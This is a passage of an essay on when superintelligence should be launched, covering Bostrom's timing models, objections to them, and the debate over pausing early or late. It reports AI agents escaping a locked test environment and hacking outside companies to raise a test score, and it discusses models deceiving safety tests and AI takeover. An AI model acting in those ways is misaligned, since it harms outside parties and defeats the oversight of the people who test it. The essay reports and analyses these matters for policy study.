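Discounting means that people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces what people stand to gain much more than what they stand to lose, so they should accept less risk. In the launch-or-never model, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

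The better life would be after superintelligence, the shorter the wait should be, since each year of waiting is a year of worse life than people could have had. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people would still want the best chance of reaching it. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a 10 per cent yearly reduction in risk, they should still wait until the risk falls to about 34 per cent, which takes over three and a half years if it starts at 50 per cent.

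A higher discount rate can also shorten the wait if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life afterwards would be twice as good and the risk starts at 50 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

The third refinement accounts for the fact that few people would flip a coin to decide whether to die now or double their remaining lifespan. Bostrom uses a standard function in which each extra year adds less to the value of a life than the one before. Its curvature, 0.26, comes from research on how people trade length of life against other things. With this curvature, doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. The refinement lengthens the waits, but launching at the best time in the main example still carries a risk of nearly 21 per cent.

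### Who can afford to wait

These averages hide conflicts between people. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. By the original formula, someone with a constant 6 per cent chance of dying each year should want to wait about three years, and someone with a 0.5 per cent chance about 24 years.

Nanda, who was in his mid-twenties, told Barnett that slowing AI down was very good for him from a purely selfish point of view. Barnett answered that about 4.3 per cent of 25-year-old American men die before they turn 45, which was similar to his estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in that time. He also asked whether Nanda had any old relatives he cared about. Bostrom thinks such attachments roughly cancel out, because old people also care about their grandchildren, who have more time.

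Many people think a policy should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick may not live to see a safer launch. He doesn't calculate how much earlier it should be.

The argument depends on how one decides who is badly off. On one view, a life is more or less complete at about seventy, and living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose the decades they still expect, so a longer wait would be better. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent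 health.

### When future generations count

All these waits would be longer if future people counted too. Bostrom had also planned to work out the best timing on an impersonal view, but he set that aside and says he may never finish it.

As Bostrom describes it, Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Under the model, people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of that background risk.

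The same method as before shows why. If b is the yearly chance of some other catastrophe, the chance of surviving both dangers is e^(−bt)(1 − p). This is highest when the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p, is growing at the proportional rate b. Its growth rate is rp/(1 − p), so the maximum is at p = b/(b + r).

This is nearly the same rule as Bostrom's, with the risk to civilisation in place of the risk to an individual. People die all the time, but civilisations seldom do, so the impersonal answer is much more patient. The lost years themselves hardly matter on this view, for the reasons given in the astronomical waste argument. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, which is only an example, and the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent, the best waits are:

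| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Counting only people alive today | Counting all future people |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | About 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | About 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | About 8 years |

The last column is sensitive to the background risk, which nobody can measure well. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, the 38-year wait would fall to about 17 years. A world with engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons might be that dangerous, and a long pause could raise or lower the danger.

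The impersonal answer also depends on a failed launch destroying all the value of the future. If Barnett is right about AI values, it might destroy very little. If an AI takeover would destroy only a tenth of the future's value, the 38-year wait falls to about 16 years. If it would destroy less than about 2 per cent, there is no reason to wait. Someone who counts future people and thinks that AI would make good use of the universe could therefore be less patient than someone who cares only about the living.

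The economist Charles Jones looks at a different trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant risk of extinction each year people use it. A planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to keep it running. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lowers mortality, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk.

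A simplified example, not Jones's own, shows how such risk cut-offs work. Suppose an ordinary year of life is worth 6 units, and AI will either kill everyone or make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income adds about 0.7 units, a year in the richer world is worth 8.3 units, and the gamble is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 28 per cent. But suppose extra income loses its value faster, so that a year can never be worth more than 7 units, however rich people become. Being ten times richer might then raise a year's value only to 6.9 units, and the cut-off falls to 13 per cent. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, the cut-off would rise to 57 per cent. People who already live comfortably have good reason to refuse a large risk for more wealth, but not necessarily for a much longer life.

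Barnett, who cites Jones, offers his own rough cut-offs for people alive today. He thinks accelerating AI is the pragmatic choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent, and accepts that delay is rational for someone who thinks extinction is very likely. But a cut-off like this applies to a choice between launching AI and never launching it. If waiting is also an option, and research could halve the risk each year, Bostrom's formula recommends waiting about two years even at a 15 per cent risk.

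### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95 per cent risk, or even a 1 per cent risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and he expects most would find the question absurd. Haggstrom thinks it would be paternalistic to reply that they are confused about their own interests, and he is not willing to be paternalistic about a gamble with everyone's life.

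Haggstrom also criticizes the decision to leave out future generations. He cares about them, as many living people do, so he thinks omitting them distorts the calculation even as an account of what existing people want. He expects Bostrom to reply that the paper only explores one moral view. Haggstrom still holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving one that includes future generations for later, even though policymakers might act on the first.

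Bostrom gave roughly that answer to readers who raised similar objections. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament". He thinks it is worth working out what each part implies, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever exist, since they spend little on the distant future and leave it large debts.

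One critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as the living die happy. The objection is strong because even a little concern for the future greatly changes the results. Another reader tested this by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the main example, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6.

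The same reader pointed out an uncomfortable implication of a footnote in the paper, which allows the risk of catastrophe to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Accepting a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the first, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the second deal would leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians. Both points help explain why people find the second deal monstrous, but neither gives a reason to accept the first.

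Other readers questioned the list of possible outcomes. In the model, a failed launch means death, but a tyrant or a hostile AI might keep people alive in misery. Suppose one failure in ten led to a life as long as the good one would have been, and as bad as that one would have been good. The best wait in the main example would grow by less than a year. If the suffering were ten times as intense, the wait would grow by six or seven years. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would shorten the best wait. If it had only a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the survivors still got their long lives, the wait would fall to under three years.

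Superintelligence might also not be the only way to live much longer. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely other medical research is to slow ageing within the next few decades, although he does calculate what would happen if death rates fell. Another asked why he ignored preserving the brains of people who die during the wait, so that doctors could revive them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer. He thought existing preservation methods had at least some chance of working, but very few people use them, and longevity research has been slow so far.

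Surgeons ask for the patient's permission, but one commenter pointed out that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner decides when to operate. Haggstrom considers this omission of consent shockingly elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and instead proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Getting that consent could take longer than the shorter waits in Bostrom's tables.

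## The case for saving the slowdown for the final stage

Bostrom's simpler models assume that safety research removes the same share of the risk every year. If research will go much faster in some years than in others, people who can get only a limited slowdown should save it for the fastest years.

Suppose a launch would have a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Supporters of a late pause expect an extra year of research to cut that risk by something like a tenth, to 27 per cent, if people take the year now, and by something like half, to 15 per cent, if they take it in the final stage. Either pause delays AGI by a year, but on these figures the later one removes five times as much risk.

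### Why a late month might buy more

The main reason to wait is access to the real system. Nobody yet knows which algorithms and architecture will produce AGI, so researchers have to study weaker models and hope their methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can run it in a closed environment, see how it fails as they gradually raise its capabilities, and build monitoring around its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

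Belrose made a similar point in the 2023 debate, arguing that people who wrote about alignment before there were interesting AIs to experiment on, including Bostrom, had led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. Daniel Filan countered that Bostrom had been right about some things and had even roughly anticipated how alignment research would develop. Astral Codex Ten sums up the long argument that followed by calling some of Bostrom's theory useful and most of his practical guesses outdated. If that is right, early research is worth doing, though much of it will become outdated.

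More capable AI should also be a better research assistant. The Claude agents that beat safety researchers' untested ideas were working on known faults in small models, and a system close to AGI might manage harder problems. A month's pause at that stage would then allow more research than a month's pause now. It would also avert more risk, because the same assistants can speed up work on the next, more capable model. If they made that work ten times faster, a developer that didn't pause would make ten months' progress in that month towards systems nobody knows how to control.

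People may also be readier to act once they can see the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, and that society might need time to harden itself against some of the new capabilities.

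Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at the leading companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In their letter, included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they ask for the option to buy time, partly because companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

Clearer danger has not persuaded everyone to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September a US Treasury official still maintained that the US can't pause because China won't. Clearer benefits could also add pressure to speed up. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader's summary of Bostrom's paper, predicts a period when medical results from AI look extremely promising and the public starts to debate whether to rush. Western politicians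 are often old, which gives them an extra incentive to hurry.

Finally, a late pause delays fewer of the benefits that AI brings before AGI. Suppose AI would bring benefits worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 units over the next four years, then 10 units a year once AGI arrives. Without a pause, the total over six years is 30. A one-year pause that holds benefits at the first year's level lowers the total to 21, because every later improvement comes a year late. Pausing at the fourth year's level lowers it only to 24. Most of the loss is the same in both cases, since either pause delays AGI by a year. The difference matters more if AI is already very useful before AGI.

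### Crunch time and the surgical pause

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) examines the common claim that time is most valuable in "crunch time", shortly before developers deploy the critical models. Extra time could go to research on technical safety, strategy and governance, or to government responses. Developers could also use it for the extra work needed to make a particular system safe, known as the alignment tax, which they can do only once that system exists.

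Stein-Perlman concluded that crunch time is broadly more valuable than the time before it, but that how much more is unclear and depends on what people want to do with the time. Much also depends on whether the people involved realise they are near the end.

Stein-Perlman also asked whether slowing down now would use up time that people might want later. He thought it mostly wouldn't, because a policy that slows dangerous AI now makes similar policies more likely in future. But a pause does use up a leading developer's head start. If a company is six months ahead and pauses for three months today, it has only three months of lead left when it reaches AGI. The case for saving a slowdown is therefore strongest when it would use up a developer's lead, and weaker when it comes from a law that could remain in force.

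Later that year, Scott Alexander included some of Stein-Perlman's points in his account of the surgical pause. One objection to the six-month halt proposed in the 2023 letter was that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Researchers would gain more from a six-month pause just before dangerous AI, when they would have better models to experiment on.

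The front-runner's lead then determines how long to pause. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years. A single leading company could in principle do this without anyone's agreement, though help from rivals or governments could lengthen the pause. Since nobody will know exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the lead is, supporters of the idea recommend being very conservative about both. But a developer that stops well before the danger and restarts well before its rivals catch up loses part of the advantage of pausing late.

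In his 2025 essay "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a window in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet too dangerous. If development would pass through that window in six months, halving the pace would give researchers a year. Pausing earlier would not lengthen the window, and waiting until it has closed may be too late. The window could close before AGI, because an AI could become dangerous by getting good at hacking, for example, while still being poor at other intellectual work.

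Greenblatt and Stastny have proposed widening such a window on purpose. According to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, they want AI to become able to automate safety work sooner relative to when it gains even more dangerous abilities. Developers would concentrate on the skills alignment research needs, such as handling messy conceptual questions, and try not to advance general capabilities too much. They also think it is safer to hand safety research over to less capable models. The post calls the proposal a bad idea but praises Greenblatt and Stastny for admitting that it might speed up AI in general.

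### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom quantifies the intuition behind a late pause in a multiphase version of his model. In this version, full AGI becomes available after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and people choose only how long to wait before deploying it. He keeps the 3 per cent discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the risk aversion from his earlier models, but lets the speed of safety progress change.

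Before AGI, in Phase 1, research removes 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Then comes what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall", as researchers start work on the actual system and use its abilities to help them. Progress fades as they solve the easier problems. He divides this second phase into four subphases:

- Phase 2a lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months), with risk falling at a rate of 70 per cent a year.
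- Phase 2b lasts one year, with a reduction of 25 per cent.
- Phase 2c lasts five years, with a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent a year.
- Phase 2d has no end, with a reduction of 2 per cent a year.

If p₀ is the risk of a launch today, the risk at time t is:

p(t) = p₀ exp(−Σ rₖΔtₖ), where rₖ = −ln(1 − gₖ)

Here gₖ is the yearly reduction in a given phase or subphase, and Δtₖ is the time spent in it so far. Phase 2a reduces risk by 70 per cent a year but lasts less than a third of a year, so it removes only about 30 per cent. By the end of Phase 2b, 1.3 years after AGI, about 52 per cent of the risk is left. Five more years at 5 per cent a year reduce that only to 40 per cent.

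A month in Phase 2a removes nearly a tenth of the remaining risk, compared with less than half of one per cent in Phase 1, where the risk falls by 5 per cent a year.

Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths and the delay. When research is fast, waiting is worthwhile even at a low level of risk. If AGI were available today, Bostrom's equations imply that people should stay in Phase 2a while the risk is above about 2 per cent, and in Phase 2b while it is above about 9 per cent. They should continue into Phase 2c, when the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, only if it is above about 27 per cent, and into Phase 2d only if it is above about 43 per cent.

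Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. It falls to 35 per cent after 3.6 months and to 26 per cent after 1.3 years, just low enough to launch. If Phase 2c removed 10 per cent a year instead of 5, it would be worth waiting until 4.1 years after AGI, when the risk would be a little over 19 per cent. If the risk started at 80 per cent, it would still be 42 per cent after 1.3 years, so people would wait through the whole of Phase 2c and launch after 6.3 years, when it would be 32 per cent.

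Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios and seven starting risks. The table gives four of those risks, each measured before any Phase 1 research:

| Years until AGI | Yearly reduction in Phases 1 and 2c | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
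| 5 | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10% | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 5% | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same few waits keep appearing because progress suddenly slows at those points. In reality it would slow gradually, so the exact figure of 1.3 years is less informative than the general pattern. The best pause is at most 1.3 years in 43 of Bostrom's 56 cases, and at most 6.3 years in all of them. With a constant 10 per cent reduction and otherwise the same settings, the best wait from a 50 per cent risk was 8.4 years. A burst of progress makes a late pause more valuable but also lets it end sooner.

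### Speeding up first

Bostrom then lets people shorten Phase 1 as well, even to zero. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, whether AGI would otherwise have taken 5, 10 or 20 years. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now if the slower phases remove 5 per cent of the risk a year, and 4.1 years from now if they remove 10 per cent. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, it is between seven and eight years from now.

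In some of the riskiest cases, it is best to hurry towards AGI but launch it later than it would have arrived by default. For example, if AGI is ten years away, the starting risk is 99 per cent and the slower phases remove 5 per cent a year, the best launch date is 8.6 months after the default arrival. It is still best to reach AGI somewhat early, to leave time for the whole burst before launch.

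These results combine two effects. The first is that rearranging the same amount of time can make the launch safer. Suppose AGI will launch in exactly five years and the risk starts at 50 per cent. Five years of Phase 1 research at 5 per cent a year would reduce the risk to 39 per cent. Reaching AGI after 3.7 years and pausing for the remaining 1.3 would reduce it to 22 per cent. Anyone who wants a safe launch should prefer the late pause here, however they value future generations.

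The other effect is that an earlier launch saves people who would have died waiting, but raises the risk. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, the risk again starts at 50 per cent and Phase 1 removes 5 per cent a year. If people did not hurry, they would launch after about 21 years, with a risk of roughly 10 per cent. Bostrom's optimum is to launch after 1.3 years, with a risk of 26 per cent. That advice depends on counting only people alive today. Someone who counts all future generations would usually want both the slow approach and the late pause.

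The calculation also assumes that the burst is equally large however quickly people reach AGI. In practice, researchers might use Phase 1 to build secure facilities, tests and monitoring tools, and without these they would get less out of the first few months with AGI. Bostrom, who summarizes his position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, since it depends on technical difficulty and on investment in a very competitive industry. He thinks company leaders and policymakers may have more choice about the pause after AGI.

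### A rule instead of a date

In the model so far, people know how risky the system is and only have to pick a date. In another version, they have to find out the risk by testing. When AGI arrives, they think its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its risk at that moment.

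At the speed of Phase 2a, the first test comes after about two months, when research has reduced the average risk to 40 per cent. If the system passes, people using Bayes' rule lower their estimate of the risk to about 24 per cent. If it fails, they raise it to about 64 per cent.

The best policy is then a rule for whether to launch or keep waiting, based on the date and the results. Bostrom finds it by working backwards in steps of 0.05 years (about 18 days) and comparing the value of launching at each step with the value of waiting for more evidence.

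If AGI is available immediately and Phase 2c removes 5 per cent of the risk each year, the average wait under this rule is 1.4 years for a system that started with a 1 per cent risk, 4.9 years for one that started at 50 per cent, and 8.9 years for one that started at 99 per cent. If people had known that the risk was only 1 per cent, they would have launched at once, so in that case their uncertainty delays the launch by more than a year on average.

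Tests can make people more or less cautious. In that scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5.1 years, compared with the best date chosen without tests, and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If Phase 2c removes 10 per cent a year, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People still do better overall, because they launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad.

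The gain in expected utility is at most 3.6 per cent in any of the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to his assumption that the tests are rare and insensitive. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Better tests would be more valuable, though even the tests he assumes could help researchers decide what to fix.

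But his tests don't account for deception. If dangerous systems can pass almost as often as safe ones, the rule is hardly better than a fixed date. The rule also works only if the people in charge obey it. A company that has promised customers a spring launch may not wait several more years because of a failed test.

### Just before AGI or just after

Alexander's surgical pause comes just before anyone builds dangerous AI, while Bostrom's comes after AGI is possible. Bostrom's model supports only the later pause, because the burst of safety progress begins when researchers have AGI-ready systems. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent and people can pause for up to 1.3 years. If they pause just before AGI and launch as soon as they have it, they get only Phase 1 progress, and the risk falls to between 26 and 28 per cent. If they wait until AGI exists and then pause, they get the burst, and the risk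 falls to a little under 16 per cent.

The real difference is probably smaller. The last model before AGI might resemble it closely, and could already do a lot of safety research. If developers reach AGI through many small improvements, there may be no clear moment when the burst starts. Bostrom admits that superintelligence might also launch gradually, and says that the ideal time to pause is when the capacity for AGI exists, "and perhaps even a fully implemented system", but before full scale-up or general deployment. For example, a developer might train a system in stages and stop several times to study it.

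A pause just before AGI also has an advantage that his safety curve leaves out, which is that nobody can steal or lose control of a system that does not exist. In the model, AI can cause the catastrophe only at launch, so people can study a finished system for years without that risk. If running the system in a laboratory had a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the late pause in the example would leave a total risk of about 20 per cent, which is still safer than stopping beforehand. If the chance were 15 per cent, the total would be about 28 per cent and the late pause would no longer be safer.

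Bostrom considers whether the world might become more dangerous around the time AGI arrives. Systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. They might also discover new medicines, but clinical trials and production would take time, so he thinks a sudden change in death rates would more likely be an increase.

In the scenario where AGI is available now and Phase 2c cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year, the best pause depends on the death rate. If the yearly death rate doubled to 5 per cent when AGI became available, the best pause would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for an initial risk of 20 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for an initial risk of 80 per cent. If the death rate instead dropped to that of healthy 20-year-olds, it would be worth waiting 18 years for an initial risk of 80 per cent.

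### How good is the evidence for a burst?

All of these results depend on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom argues for but does not measure. His eight scenarios don't test it either, because they vary the time to AGI and the speed of the slower phases but all include 0.3 years at 70 per cent and a year at 25 per cent.

Nobody can measure this directly yet, because nobody has launched an AGI or can observe how the chance of a catastrophe changes from month to month. The available evidence comes from weaker models. The automated researchers described earlier found improvements for all ten known faults within 48 hours, which shows how fast work can go when researchers have a model to work on and a clear measure of success. But they chose among faults that people had already found, and a new system may have others.

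Some findings suggest that access to the real system matters a great deal. For example, forecasts of how far bad behaviour would spread in a new model were sometimes badly wrong, and only tests on that model could reveal the errors. But the automated researchers' best methods also worked on larger models than the ones they had experimented on. The more often methods carry over to larger models, the less researchers lose by working early, and the smaller the burst when AGI arrives.

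Companies could gather better evidence with each new model. Before training it, researchers could use its predecessors to predict its faults and prepare fixes. After training, they could record how many faults they had missed and how quickly they fixed them. If researchers in each generation made most of their progress in the first few months with the finished model, Bostrom's curve would look much more plausible. It would still be a guess about AGI, which may be better at hiding its faults than earlier models.

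The case for a late pause doesn't depend on Bostrom's exact numbers. If the burst were only half as strong, with research in Phases 2a and 2b going at half the speed, a 1.3-year pause after AGI would reduce a 30 per cent risk to about 22 per cent. The same pause before AGI, with research removing 10 per cent of the risk a year, would reduce it to 26 per cent. The late pause would still remove about twice as much risk as the early one, compared with almost four times as much under Bostrom's assumptions. That advantage disappears if a late pause is less than half as likely to happen as one now.

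## The case for slowing down earlier

People who want to slow down soon doubt that anyone will manage to stop when AGI is close, either because nobody will notice in time or because the last steps will go too fast for governments to react. They don't usually deny that researchers could learn more from a system at that stage.

### How likely a late slowdown has to be

In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, and a year of extra research cuts it by 3 percentage points now or by 15 in the final stage. Suppose people can have only one of those years, and the early one is certain to happen. The late year is still the better choice if its chance of happening is above one in five, because a 20 per cent chance of removing 15 points removes 3 points on average, the same as the early year. If the late year would remove only 6 points, its chance of happening would have to be above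 one half.

Neither an early slowdown nor a late one is certain to happen. If an early one would remove E points and has probability q of happening, and a late one would remove L points and has probability p, waiting is better when pL is greater than qE. For example, if an early slowdown has a 60 per cent chance of happening and would remove 3 points, waiting is better if a late one that would remove 15 points has more than a 12 per cent chance of happening. If the late one would remove only 6 points, its chance must be above 30 per cent.

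One advocate of stopping immediately argues that waiting works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and keep the ability to stop until then. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it falls to 22 per cent, which would barely justify waiting even if a year's pause later on removed 15 percentage points of risk.

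The value of waiting also depends on whether a late slowdown would happen when it would do the most good. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be hidden or visible, and a year's slowdown late in development removes 20 points of risk if it is hidden and 10 if it is visible. The average is still 15. But if people slow down only for dangers they can see, waiting is worth 5 points on average, not the 7.5 implied by a 50 per cent chance of removing 15.

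### Recognising the moment

Some of the best-known measures of AI progress have become hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours".

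ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small interactive environments that are all solvable by humans, has a different problem, which is that a model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9 per cent under one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A rule that called for a pause at 90 per cent would have taken effect only if its drafters had chosen the second set-up.

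Developers also measure how much of their own research AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic says Claude led less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Each company chooses its own measures and when to publish them, and an average can hide how the work is divided, which matters most. If AI leads 26 per cent of the work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project or run about a quarter of the projects from start to finish. A company whose AI ran whole projects would be much closer to losing track of its own research.

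In November, METR published a more independent measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

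Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The report quickly led to disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company said in early November that it might soon meet this threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading her colleagues' findings that Anthropic already had. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company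 would soon publish its own view of where it stood, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even close observers did not foresee the acceleration. thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such surprises. In its model, progress becomes self-reinforcing once AI's contribution to AI research grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. This can begin before any speed-up is visible, and it isn't tied to a particular level of capability.

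Supporters of a late pause can answer that nobody has to identify the exact moment to stop. If a year's pause well before AGI removed 9 points of risk instead of 15, its chance of happening would have to exceed one in three rather than one in five. The recent measurements are too rough to give a date, but they show that AI is speeding up its own development. Anyone who planned to slow down when that happened has to explain why it is still too early.

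### How long the last stretch would last

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take seriously the possibility that AI research compresses years of progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their calculation starts when AI can do all AI research, so that better software immediately means more or better researchers. If A is the quality of the software, it grows according to:

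dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

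The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If β were 1.50, each doubling would take about 7 per cent longer than the last, and progress would gradually slow. The uncertainty ranges for two of the three areas include values at which that would happen. The estimates also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

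Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already helps AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. By their rough estimates, it does if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

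The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers claimed that AI had made them four times as productive over that period. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be only about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

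Anthropic's staff have since claimed roughly that. In October they told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those figures were accurate, recent progress would be above the threshold unless the index rose by more than about 4.5 points in those months. But the answers came from informal Slack polls, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. Even if staff did work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole wouldn't, because experiments still need computing power.

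The two papers are compatible because Chan and colleagues describe what might happen after full automation, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the period before it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up first at tasks with clear right answers, such as programming and mathematics, and perhaps to remain much slower at messier work. Governments could therefore have more time than they would infer from rapidly rising benchmark scores.

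Faster progress just before AGI would make a late slowdown harder to carry out but more valuable. If AI would take six months at today's pace to pass through Carlsmith's window, in which it can help greatly with safety without yet being too dangerous, it would take about 18 days at ten times that pace. A government that needed a month to agree on a halt would miss the window. But each month of a halt that took effect in time would delay ten months' worth of progress at today's pace. Acting that quickly would require an agreement made beforehand that sets out the conditions for a halt.

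### Danger inside the laboratory

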